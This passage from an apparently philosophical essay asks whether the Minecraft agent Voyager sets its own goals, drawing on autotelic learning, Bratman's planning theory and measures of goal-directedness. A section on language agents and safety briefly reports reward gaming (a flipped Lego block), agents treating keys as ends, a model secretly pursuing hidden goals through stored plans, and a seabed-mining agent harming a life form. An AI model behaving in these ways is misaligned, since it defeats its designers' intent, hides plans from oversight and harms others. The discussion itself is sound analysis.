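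This gap does not rule Voyager out as an autotelic agent, because learning progress is only one rule for choosing goals, and Colas and colleagues count novelty as another. Intrinsic motivation is a harder condition for Voyager to meet. An autotelic agent should explore for the sake of novelty, surprise or progress, not for an outside reward. In most of the agents Colas and colleagues review, some internal quantity provides this motivation. Voyager computes no such quantity, and a standing instruction in its prompt steers it toward new things. Anyone who calls Voyager autotelic therefore has to show that a written instruction can serve as intrinsic motivation.

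### Language models as a source of goals

Researchers had good reason to use language models to help choose goals. An agent guided by learning progress alone can get stuck on trivial variations, such as endless new ways to arrange the silverware. That example comes from *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley had invented novelty search. *OMNI* argues that every formula for novelty or interest so far has rewarded something people would find pointless. It proposes asking a language model instead, on the theory that the model has absorbed a sense of what people find interesting from the vast amount they have written.

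OMNI first gives each task a weight based on learning progress. A language model then takes the tasks the agent already does well as input and sorts the others into interesting and boring. OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. Zhang and colleagues tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. They took 15 tasks from the game and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks such as finding a key or opening a door, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks the agent learned over ten runs.

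| Environment | Tasks chosen at random | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI and 60% in the kitchen. In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues decided beforehand which tasks were interesting and gave the language model examples of such choices. The Crafter result shows that the model could reproduce their sorting and that the sorting helps, but not that the model has interests.

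The kitchen experiment is closer to Voyager because it had no list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed new tasks during training and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. It therefore supplied both parts of a goal, $z_g$ and $R_g$, while OMNI tracked learning progress on the growing set of tasks. An agent can thus invent tasks and also measure its learning progress on them, which Voyager does not do. OMNI was compared with methods that used randomly assembled tasks, many of them far too hard, so part of its advantage probably comes from GPT-4 proposing feasible tasks, whether or not they were interesting.

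*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023) extended the idea to a text-based cooking game, where its agent, LMA3, acquired a large set of skills with no predefined goals or reward functions. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes the environment for each new task in code, then checks whether the task is new by comparing it with the most similar ones in an archive. Voyager has no separate novelty check, which may be one reason its library contains near-duplicates.

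MAGELLAN uses a language model to predict learning progress, because an agent cannot keep testing itself on each of thousands of goals. Gaven and colleagues feed a goal's description to a small language model and train it, together with a small added network, to predict the agent's chance of success. They keep older copies of this predictor and estimate learning progress as the difference between the old and new predictions. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, practice on one goal also updates the estimates for others like it.

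The MAGELLAN paper tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects, grows plants with water and feeds them to animals. Of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, for example because the scene contained no water, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. Over 500,000 practice episodes and eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success in every category without using goal groups defined by experts. A method with those groups learned faster because it could set aside all the impossible goals at once. On goals the agent had never practiced, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and 0.09 for the method with expert groups.

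MAGELLAN's agent estimates its own competence but chooses from goals its designers generated, whereas Voyager's task proposer writes new goals without measuring competence.

OMNI relies on the premise that language models share human interests. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports the first direct test of how models and people choose goals over time, comparing five models with 175 people. On each of 144 turns in a game, players choose one of six potions and try to work out its recipe. They then take a surprise test on all the recipes. Players received no extra reward for learning recipes, so what to learn was largely their own choice.

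People gradually worked through the potions and then rehearsed them. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to find one recipe that worked and repeat it, so they succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also preferred the easier potions but did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people, although it spread its choices less evenly. Prompting the models to reason step by step or to act as human participants helped little. Newer models may behave differently, and a game with six options is much narrower than Minecraft.

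These results are evidence against treating a model's choices as a stand-in for human interests, but an agent could set its own goals even if people would not choose the same ones. The differences between models give some support to the view that agents do this, since all of them played the same game and the experimenters did not tell them which potion to make. However, several models favored whichever potion came first on the menu, which looks more like a quirk of processing than a preference.

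### The argument from human drives

No person wrote Voyager's tasks, apart from the fixed first task and the clean-ups of a full inventory. The tasks also depend on what the agent has encountered. In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent in a desert should learn to harvest sand and cactus before iron. Voyager attempts each task, judges the result and drops it after repeated failure. Most observers would say that a person who spent a free afternoon this way was setting her own goals.

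One objection is that Voyager looks for new things only because its designers told it to. Defenders can answer that people did not choose their basic drives either. Colas and colleagues attribute the human urge to discover skills to evolution, which favored whatever led to more surviving offspring. A child who decides to build a tower did not choose the curiosity behind that decision, but the tower is still her goal. By the same reasoning, Voyager's goals can be its own even though its drive to explore came from its designers.

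This answer works against anyone who holds that goals must originate entirely within the agent. It does not settle the matter, because having a drive that came from elsewhere is different from following an instruction. The child's curiosity is a product of evolution, but nobody asked her to build the tower. She need not know anything about reproductive success, and adults who use contraception work against the outcome that evolution favored without disobeying anyone. In Voyager, by contrast, GPT-4 names every task in response to a prompt that contains a standing instruction with definite content.

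Two papers raise related doubts about artificial motivation in general. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) calls the motivation that engineers build into learning agents an "approximate, synthetic version" because it only rewards certain kinds of solution, whereas a motivated person takes an interest in the task itself and may recast it to make it more enjoyable. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that in earlier autotelic systems an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress. It describes Voyager's curriculum as "prompted"; Cloos, Norelli and colleagues gave their own agents no task.

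Defenders reply, drawing on the example of Agent57, that the instruction goes to GPT-4, which is only one component of Voyager. They count the whole program, including its prompts, as the agent, and nobody outside that program gives it orders during a run. The standing instruction is then part of the agent's makeup. Much like a child's curiosity, it stays constant, favors new things over familiar ones and leaves the particular goals open. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) accepts that an agent's implementation or system prompt always constrains the goals it invents, and adds that there is "no absolute open-endedness", but human bodies and brains constrain human goals too.

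Another reply is that instructions can become a person's own. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022) builds on the work of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky and proposes agents that turn their exchanges with others into tools for their own thinking. A child whose parents keep telling her to look both ways eventually does so without being told, and the habit is then her own. But this process changes the learner, and nothing comparable happens to GPT-4 during a Voyager run. The program has to supply the instruction again at every call. The reply would apply to a model that had acquired the same tendency through training and kept it without the instruction.

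The argument about boundaries applies to Voyager, but it also has a consequence that few defenders would want to accept. If any prompt inside the program counts as part of the agent, then an agent with the fixed prompt "get a diamond" has set itself the goal of getting a diamond. Defenders can reply that Voyager generates its tasks, while the diamond agent is given its goal. But this supports only the claim that Voyager sets its own tasks, such as smelting iron or catching fish. Voyager did not generate its aim of discovering diverse things, which was given in its prompt like the diamond agent's goal.

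## The view that the agent carries out its designer's instruction to explore

If the aim of discovering diverse things came from Wang and colleagues, Voyager's tasks may in a sense be theirs too, although they wrote hardly any of them. On this view, Voyager is a delegate, because its designers stated the aim and GPT-4 chooses tasks to pursue it.

Voyager's design supports this view. Its top goal is a sentence in the task proposer's prompt, and the rules below that sentence exclude classes of task including building, planting and trading. GPT-4 cannot revise the goal or the rules, a limit that *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes as unavoidable in any agent with a system prompt. Voyager repeats the same instructions word for word in every call, so the ban on planting would remain even if a run turned up good reasons to plant.

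On this view, every task carries out the instruction by helping the agent discover things or by being a discovery itself. Crafting a furnace helps because the agent needs one to smelt metal, while catching its first pufferfish is a discovery. A task can be both, since the first furnace is also a new item.

### Filling in a partial plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning explains why choosing such tasks need not amount to choosing a goal. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) argues that an intention is more than a mixture of desires and beliefs. People decide in advance what to do, and an intention is usually part of a larger plan that coordinates their actions over time. Intentions therefore have to fit together in a way that desires do not. For example, someone can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but it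 would be irrational to intend to do both.

Plans rarely include every step. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes a design for artificial agents with limited time to think. It calls a plan structurally partial when the plan settles an end but leaves the means for later. In its example, a woman decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but puts off deciding which route to take and whether to pay with Visa or MasterCard. When she settles on MasterCard, she forms a new intention that fills in her plan, but her end is still to get the book.

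A partial plan guides later reasoning by posing a problem, such as how to get the book, and by ruling out options that conflict with it. If the woman intends to pay in cash, she can't also plan to spend all her cash at lunch. Bratman and colleagues give their artificial agent a filter to remove such options, and call a filter "leaky" if it lets through options it should stop. In Voyager, the standing instruction poses the problem of what to discover next, and the prompt's rules serve as the filter. Voyager's library includes a program for planting an oak sapling, which suggests that this filter is leaky.

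Their design also separates the plans an agent has adopted from a "plan library" of recipes it could use. Voyager's skill library is a store of such recipes, so having a program for making a fishing rod does not commit the agent to going fishing.

The theory fits Voyager less neatly in two places. The first is a component that Bratman and colleagues include to respond to changes in the environment by proposing options that are not means to anything the agent already intends. For example, the woman on her way to the bookstore might see a friend in a café and go in. Voyager's instruction is to find new things, so when it comes across amethyst and mines it, it is still carrying out that instruction, as it would be in most other apparent detours.

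The theory also describes someone who adopts a plan and can give it up. Bratman and colleagues hold that a rational agent must sometimes reconsider its plans, and they include a mechanism for this. Voyager can drop a task after four failed attempts, but it cannot drop the standing instruction to explore. Bratman's theory supports the claim that Voyager's tasks are not new ends, but it does not establish whose plan they belong to. To argue that the plan is the designer's, a defender of this view has to point out that Wang and colleagues wrote the instruction and that the agent cannot change it.

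### An employee and a run of tasks

Suppose the owner of a gift shop tells an employee to find new products that don't need refrigeration and don't cost over $50. The employee decides to visit a trade fair and brings back samples of a folding lamp and a bamboo toothbrush, neither of which the owner had heard of. She has made every choice that a customer will notice, but stocking the shop is still the owner's project. If the lamps don't sell, the owner can send her to look for something else. She would have a new goal of her own if she started importing lamps for herself, or kept looking for them on weekends after the owner called off the search.

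The comparison is imperfect because the employee has purposes of her own. She took on the owner's project for wages, and she could refuse or resign. Voyager never agreed to its instruction and has no other purposes that following it would serve. This makes "delegate" a loose word for Voyager, but it also means the agent has no obvious goal other than the one its designers gave it.

The run below is invented, but the agent in Voyager's first trial obtained every item that the run's mining, crafting, fishing and smelting tasks would produce.

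| Task | What the designers fixed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Mine 1 wood log | The task itself, as the first in the code | Which tree to cut |
| Craft 1 wooden pickaxe | The wording of the task and the request for better tools | Whether to make a pickaxe or a sword first |
| Smelt 3 raw iron | The request for better materials and a ready-made smelting function | The quantity, and whether to smelt copper first |
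| Craft 1 iron chestplate | The request for better equipment | Whether to make armor before exploring further |
| Catch 1 fish | The request for new things | Whether to fish at all |
| Smelt 1 cactus, which makes green dye | The request for new things | Nearly everything about the choice |
| Dig a shelter at nightfall | A ban on the task | Nothing, if GPT-4 follows the rule |
| Put useless items in a chest | The task itself, once the inventory is full | Which items are useless |

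Wang and colleagues also tested a version of Voyager with ten tasks that they wrote themselves, from mining three logs to mining a diamond. In that version, the agent chose only how to carry out each task. The automatic curriculum leaves much more up to the agent, but how much varies from one task to the next.

The lists of items the agent collected give a rough idea of how much the instruction leaves open. Over three trials with the same prompt, the agent obtained 105 different items, 30 of them in every trial and 52 in only one. The shared items include a full set of iron armor, which takes 24 ingots and is unnecessary for reaching the diamond level of the tech tree. The agent probably got the armor every time because the prompt asked for better equipment. Many of the 52 are found only in certain areas, such as cactus, snowballs and kelp. However, an agent can pick up items such as dirt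 or gravel without anyone having proposed that as a task.

### Underspecification

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, define "underspecification" as the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers provide, without a concrete specification of how. Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and writes up the results, while a more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest. The user no longer picks the papers, and may not be able to, but she still chooses the topic.

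Underspecification is one of four characteristics that Chan and colleagues associate with greater agency. The others are affecting the world without a human in between, acting as if designed for a particular measurable objective, and making decisions over time that depend on one another. They compare underspecification to principal-agent theory, in which a principal delegates work to an agent without explaining how to do it. People are the principals here, and under the definition they supply the goal. A system can therefore become more agentic by needing less instruction while still pursuing a goal that people gave it. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems and their safety policies, uses nearly the same definition and also refers to a goal "provided to" the system.

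Voyager's instruction leaves open both how to reach a goal and what there is to discover, and the definition covers only the first. Defenders of the view that Voyager carries out its designer's instruction can answer that each discovery is one way of satisfying that instruction, but Voyager still has more to decide than the system that writes a literature review.

Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" partly to counter the belief that designers control what their systems do. They also insist that people remain responsible for the results, just as an employer can be liable for harm done by a badly chosen employee. Likewise, Wang and colleagues could be the source of Voyager's goal and responsible for its behavior without having foreseen the pufferfish.

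### Goals that people can read

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the goals of such agents are found in text. They describe a "language agent" as a language model combined with files of ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. The surrounding program gives each sentence its role by determining how the model processes it. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents each start with a written backstory that includes their goals. One resident, Sam Moore, spends the day asking his neighbors for votes in a local election, and his goal of running can be read in the text.

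Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count Voyager among their examples. On their account, its goal would be the sentence about diverse things, which people wrote and can read. But they do not conclude that such a goal belongs to the designer rather than the agent. Their argument requires only that agents behave as though they had beliefs and desires, and they are sympathetic to the idea that some really do.

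They are concerned about safety and think goals written in plain language help in three ways. Designers usually train an AI system by turning the goal into a mathematical function, which the system may satisfy without doing what they meant. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The agent learned to flip the red block over instead. With a language agent, the researchers could have written down what they wanted.

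Trained agents can also come to treat a means as an end. Researchers trained an agent to open chests in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to one with more keys than chests, it pursued keys for their own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to understand that spare keys are useless. They also argue that people can read a language agent's stored goals and plans, which makes dangerous goals and plans easier to catch.

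They illustrate how much this might matter with an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith of the chance that people lose control of artificial general intelligence, with catastrophic results, if someone builds it:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

The factors are four probabilities, each conditional on those before it: (1) that safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones, (2) that some systems receive inputs that lead them to seek power, (3) that this permanently disempowers humanity, and (4) that the outcome counts as an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third factors by ten and halve the second, which lowers the overall probability to about 0.05%. Milder reductions give about 1.9%. The sizes of the reductions are their own judgments.

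Voyager fits their account of readable goals better than their claim that such goals have a clear interpretation. An observer can easily check whether a goal like putting a red block on a blue one has been met. The sentence in Voyager's prompt shows what the designers asked for, but nobody could predict the agent's next task from it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider the worry that the model inside an agent might have its own goals and secretly pursue them through its plans. They answer that the model does not know its outputs drive an agent, and that because its weights do not change, it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The argument about memory applies reasonably well to Voyager, which carries over little besides its task lists and its library. Their claim that the model is unaware of its role applies less well, because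 Voyager's designers tell GPT-4 in its prompts that it is guiding a Minecraft player and that later programs will reuse its code.

An agent can also be dangerous because it sticks to its instructions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine one that mines the seabed, out of contact with its operators, and meets an unknown intelligent life form that the mining harms. They accept that the agent might keep mining, though they think a person might do the same. The harm would then come from a goal that people gave the agent, in a situation those people had not foreseen.

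Kirk-Giannini's *Is Alignment Unsafe?* responds to Inchul Yum, who argues that agents that reliably do what people want are also easier to misuse, so making them more controllable probably makes the world less safe. Kirk-Giannini agrees that misuse is a serious risk, but he argues that the right comparison is with a world in which AI advances without such agents, where many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, could also happen. He also objects that Yum's list omits a catastrophe caused by loss of control, which language agents are supposed to make less likely. Neither disputes that these agents are easier to direct. If that is true of Voyager, anyone who can edit its prompt can give it a different purpose.

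### Whether so vague an instruction explains anything

Critics of this view can object that the instruction to "discover diverse things" would fit almost anything Voyager did. If Voyager had caught squid instead of cod, or made a clock instead of a spyglass, defenders would have said it was carrying out the instruction then too. The instruction therefore doesn't explain why Voyager chose one over the other.

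Wang and colleagues' experiments also make this view harder to defend, because they indicate that the instruction alone does not produce Voyager's behavior. They gave three other language-model agents the task "explore the world and get as many items as possible", which is close to Voyager's instruction. Two of them, ReAct and Reflexion, never collected more than five different items in a trial, whereas Voyager collected at least 58. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to how abstract the goal is.

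Defenders can reply that the instruction rules some things out. An agent would violate it by spending its whole run on one castle, filling chest after chest with cobblestone, or stopping for good after finding a diamond. GPT-4 seems to have broken a rule when it proposed planting a sapling, which would be impossible if the instruction permitted everything. The instruction explains why Voyager keeps moving on to new things and why its tasks are mostly mining, crafting and fighting. The particular items it collected, such as cactus in one trial and snowballs in another, depended on its surroundings.

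The results for ReAct and Reflexion are weaker evidence against this view, because how well an agent pursues a goal doesn't determine whose goal it is. An employee sent to a trade fair by a business owner may find nothing, but she is still looking on the owner's behalf.

This defense depends on what the prompt contains. If the whole prompt were "do whatever you like", any action would comply, and it would be uninformative to describe the agent as carrying out its designer's goal. The restrictions on Voyager's tasks therefore support the view that the agent carries out its designer's goal as much as the sentence about diverse things does, and the view would be weaker for an agent without them.

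### Who decides what is diverse

Another objection is that the tasks depend on how the model interprets the instruction, not on how the designer does. An agent could discover diverse things by visiting every biome or by dying in as many ways as possible. The prompt steers GPT-4 toward better tools, but it does not specify whether a new dye is more interesting than another kind of fish. A different model might interpret the same prompt differently. In the potion game that Molinaro and colleagues used, models given the same choices behaved quite differently.

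This objection also challenges the use of Bratman's theory. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, a philosophy dissertation that draws on Aristotle and Kant, treats making an end more specific as a different kind of deliberation from finding means to it. Someone who wants a good retirement has to work out what a good one would be before she can save for it. Deciding that green dye is a worthwhile discovery is closer to specifying the end than to choosing a means, so GPT-4 may be doing more than filling in a plan.

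Defenders can answer that delegates routinely have to interpret their instructions. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* argues that a client who wants to benefit from a contractor's local knowledge cannot specify the work completely, and that a helpful contractor often has to go beyond the literal request. The employee had to decide whether "new" meant new to the shop or new to the world. If she had come back with last year's calendars, the owner could have told her she had misunderstood.

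Wang and colleagues have authority over Voyager, since they can rewrite the prompt if they dislike how GPT-4 interprets it. They have already narrowed that interpretation by explaining, in their rule against shelters, that the player does not want to stay in one place.

Falcone and Castelfranchi, who study delegation to software agents, analyze a contractor's autonomy by how much the client delegates, and add that the contractor can expand or restrict what it was given. By this measure, Wang and colleagues delegated the choice of tasks within certain classes to GPT-4. GPT-4 went beyond that when it proposed planting a sapling, but doing so once does not make the rest of the work its own project.

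Another reply is that Wang and colleagues chose to rely on GPT-4's judgment of what is interesting, much as a shop owner might hire a buyer for her taste. This makes GPT-4's judgment part of the designers' plan, and they can still overrule it. But nobody does so during a run, and GPT-4 determines what their instruction means for tasks such as making green dye.

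## The view that goal-setting comes in degrees

If Wang and colleagues supplied Voyager's aim and GPT-4 decided what would satisfy it, Voyager's goals may be partly self-set and partly instructed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science. In one from 1997, an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda". In another, from 1999, agents act to meet "their design objectives". Voyager partly fits both. A third view therefore treats agency as several properties, each of which a system can have to a different degree. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) recommends this approach over a search for one canonical definition.

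### Dimensions of agency

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions. The last column below applies them to Voyager.

| Dimension | What it measures | Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Whether the system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and despite disturbances; at a higher level, whether it weighs the value of possible outcomes | Keeps looking for new items in any landscape and after failures |
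| Autonomy | Whether it can start acting without someone else's prompting; at a higher level, whether it learns and develops novel goals | Needs no further input once a person starts it; novel goals are in dispute |
| Efficacy | Whether it affects the world without help | Low, because its world is virtual |
| Planning | Whether it has learned that one outcome can help bring about another, and how far ahead it can plan | Makes a furnace in order to smelt iron, but keeps no long-term plan |
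| Intentionality | Whether it acts for reasons, which may require beliefs and the ability to reflect on its reasons | GPT-4 writes out reasoning before naming a task, which does not settle the matter |

Dung treats goal-setting as part of autonomy. A highly autonomous system must be able to develop goals its designer did not intentionally give it, as cats do when they acquire new preferences. A goal in Dung's sense is something a system aims for in many different situations. By this standard, Voyager invents tasks but probably not goals. For example, it decided to smelt a cactus into green dye, although the task proposer's prompt never mentions dye. But Voyager makes at most four attempts at a task and normally moves on after one success. Only its search for new things lasts through the whole run, and the designers asked for that.

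Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment, and it counts for more in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity is the complexity of the goals a system can form or pursue, and generality is the range of roles and tasks it can handle. They score four systems, including AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Waymo's driverless car. The Voyager row is an estimate based on their definitions.

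| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Voyager (estimate) | 4 | 1 or 2 | 4 or 5 | 1 |

Voyager's score for goal complexity depends on how one reads level 5, the top level. A system at level 4 can break a complex goal into many subgoals and balance them. A system at level 5 can also work out what a vaguely stated objective requires and create its own goal structures without limit. Voyager certainly interprets vaguely stated objectives. Whether it creates its own goal structures is disputed, and the rules against building and trading limit them in any case. The debate about Voyager therefore needs to treat these two level 5 abilities separately.

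Neither account yields a single score for how far an agent sets its own goals. Dung ranks one system above another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. Voyager and the Waymo car could be ranked this way only if Voyager's goal complexity is no higher than 4.

### Would the agent act differently if its actions had different effects?

Two groups of researchers have turned the vague idea of pursuing a goal into formal tests. Both build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that people can attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior.

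*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

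$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it heads left, 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this. If it switches direction, it counts as an agent.

The same test can be applied to Voyager in a desert, where Wang and colleagues would like it to collect sand and cactus before iron. If the game were modified so that breaking a cactus yielded nothing, and GPT-4 read this on an edited wiki page, it would presumably propose something else. Without the page, Voyager would fail to collect cactus, and later proposals could take the recorded failure into account. Voyager would therefore probably pass the test. Kenton and colleagues generally do not count a trained reinforcement-learning policy as an agent, because it no longer changes after training. GPT-4's weights are also fixed, but its prompt changes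 as failures are recorded.

A further step separates ends from means. The mouse cares how slippery the ice is only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If position didn't affect that, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so position is a means. Now suppose Voyager is in the desert and already has a cactus, so another one wouldn't add to its discoveries. If it then stopped adapting to whether cacti could be harvested, cactus would be a means and discovery the end. Voyager probably would stop, because its prompt has a rule against needless repetition, unless it needed cactus for something else.

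### How well does a supposed goal predict behavior?

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure a degree. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares how well one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal with how well one can predict them by guessing at random:

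$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|} \right) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy and $U$ is the supposed goal, written as a function that scores outcomes. $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. $\Pi_U$ is a set of model policies, one for each achievable level of success at $U$, and each is as random as that level allows. Because $\Pi_U$ covers every level, a clumsy agent can still count as pursuing a goal. The measure uses the model policy that best predicts $\pi$.

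In a version of the mouse example without ice, a mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for a choice between two options. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A single choice of cactus would fit many goals, so measuring Voyager this way would take many runs. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers start it 100 times, half in deserts and half in forests with iron nearby, and that it always chooses between cactus and iron. Only cactus gives it a new item in the desert, and only iron does in the forest. If it picks the task that gives a new item 90 times, its score for the goal of finding new items is

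$$0.9 \log 0.9 + 0.1 \log 0.1 + \log 2 \approx 0.37$$

A simple program hard-coded to choose cactus in 90% of deserts and iron in 90% of forests would get the same score. Kenton and colleagues would not count that program as an agent, because it would keep choosing cactus even if cacti stopped yielding anything.

The measure also depends on how easily a goal can be met. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a small grid where an agent must reach a target without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and scored an optimal policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because more ways of acting would have succeeded anyway. The score stayed high when an algorithm instead searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behavior, because the agent went to the nearest target squares and so appeared to be pursuing those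 in particular.

Many different behaviors would satisfy the goal "discover as many diverse things as possible." In a desert, Voyager could therefore score higher for the goal of getting cactus than for the goal of discovering diverse things, even if it collects cactus only as a means to discovery. A narrow goal can predict Voyager's behavior well without being one Voyager has set for itself.

Low scores can mislead too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may keep failing because it lacks ability, not because it lacks the goal. This could apply to ReAct and Reflexion, which collected almost nothing when Wang and colleagues told them to get as many items as possible. The choice of what to measure also matters, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score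 for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions. Researchers would therefore have to score Voyager on what happens in the game, not on the task names GPT-4 writes.

### Why the tests do not identify who chose the goal

Both tests could support the claim that Voyager pursues new discoveries. They would give the same results if GPT-4 had written the standing instruction itself in an earlier call, or if training had given it the same tendency without any instruction. In either case, the agent would respond to the same changes in the game and make the same choices.

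Adding the designers to the analysis does not solve this. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room. They consider the thermostat and its designers together to be an agent, because the designers would have built it differently in that case. But when they apply their method to a person and a robot that share a goal, it wrongly assigns all the decisions to a single agent. It might also merge Wang and colleagues with Voyager if both aim at diverse discoveries, which would not help us tell them apart.

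Researchers could instead vary the instruction. MacDermott and colleagues note that for agents that take instructions, the measure has to include the instruction to fully capture their goal-directedness. If Voyager looked for diverse things under one prompt and for a single diamond under another, the hypothesis that it follows the prompt would predict its behavior well, which would be good evidence that the instruction steers the agent. Researchers would still have to check the prompt's history to find out who wrote the instruction.

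*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables an observer includes. The choice of cactus starts with Voyager in a model that contains only the game and the task proposer, but if the model also includes the prompt and the people who wrote it, they explain part of that choice. Colas and colleagues' example of Agent57 raised the same difficulty about where to draw an agent's boundary.

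### Three agents compared

Neither test covers where a goal came from, so a useful profile has to record that separately. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of conversations with chatbots, similarly distinguishes between forming goals, carrying them out, adapting to events and setting boundaries. The table compares Voyager with an agent told to make a diamond pickaxe and with a hypothetical agent whose prompt explains how to act in Minecraft but gives no goal.

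| | Voyager | Agent with one fixed goal | Agent with no task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the end? | The designers, in the standing instruction | Whoever assigns the pickaxe | Nobody in writing; any end comes from the model and its situation |
| Who picks the tasks? | GPT-4, apart from the first task and inventory clean-ups | The model, by breaking the goal into steps | The model |
| Who judges success? | The critic, under the designers' prompt, or a person who replaces it | A critic or a programmed check for the pickaxe | The model, if anyone does |
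| Who can stop the run? | The person running it | The person running it; it can also end once the pickaxe is made | The person running it |
| Can the agent revise the end? | No | No | Yes, since no instruction fixes one |

Voyager resembles the fixed-goal agent in the first and last rows, because in both cases people set an end that the agent cannot change. But Voyager decides more of what it does along the way, which makes it closer to the agent with no task. The tech tree determines most of the fixed-goal agent's steps to a diamond pickaxe, whereas Voyager can choose other tasks, such as fishing.

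The idea of degrees therefore fits Voyager's choice of tasks well. It fits the source of Voyager's overall goal less well, since Voyager cannot revise its instruction, just as the other agent cannot give up on the pickaxe. The fourth row is the same for all three agents, so being able to stop an agent is not evidence of having chosen its goal.

### Responsibility for the end

Critics can object that a profile leaves out what matters most, which is who is responsible for the goal. Suppose Voyager joined a shared world and took apart another player's house to get a kind of plank it had not yet collected. The owner would want to know who was to blame, and an autonomy score of 4 would not settle that. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, treat the origin of goals as decisive. They deny that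 current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within rigid limits set by preprogrammed objectives.

The objection is a fair one to make about the published dimensions. Dung wants an account of agency that is neutral about a system's origins, so that both evolved and designed systems can qualify, and sets aside moral agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention liability as a separate governance problem. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming robust moral responsibility.

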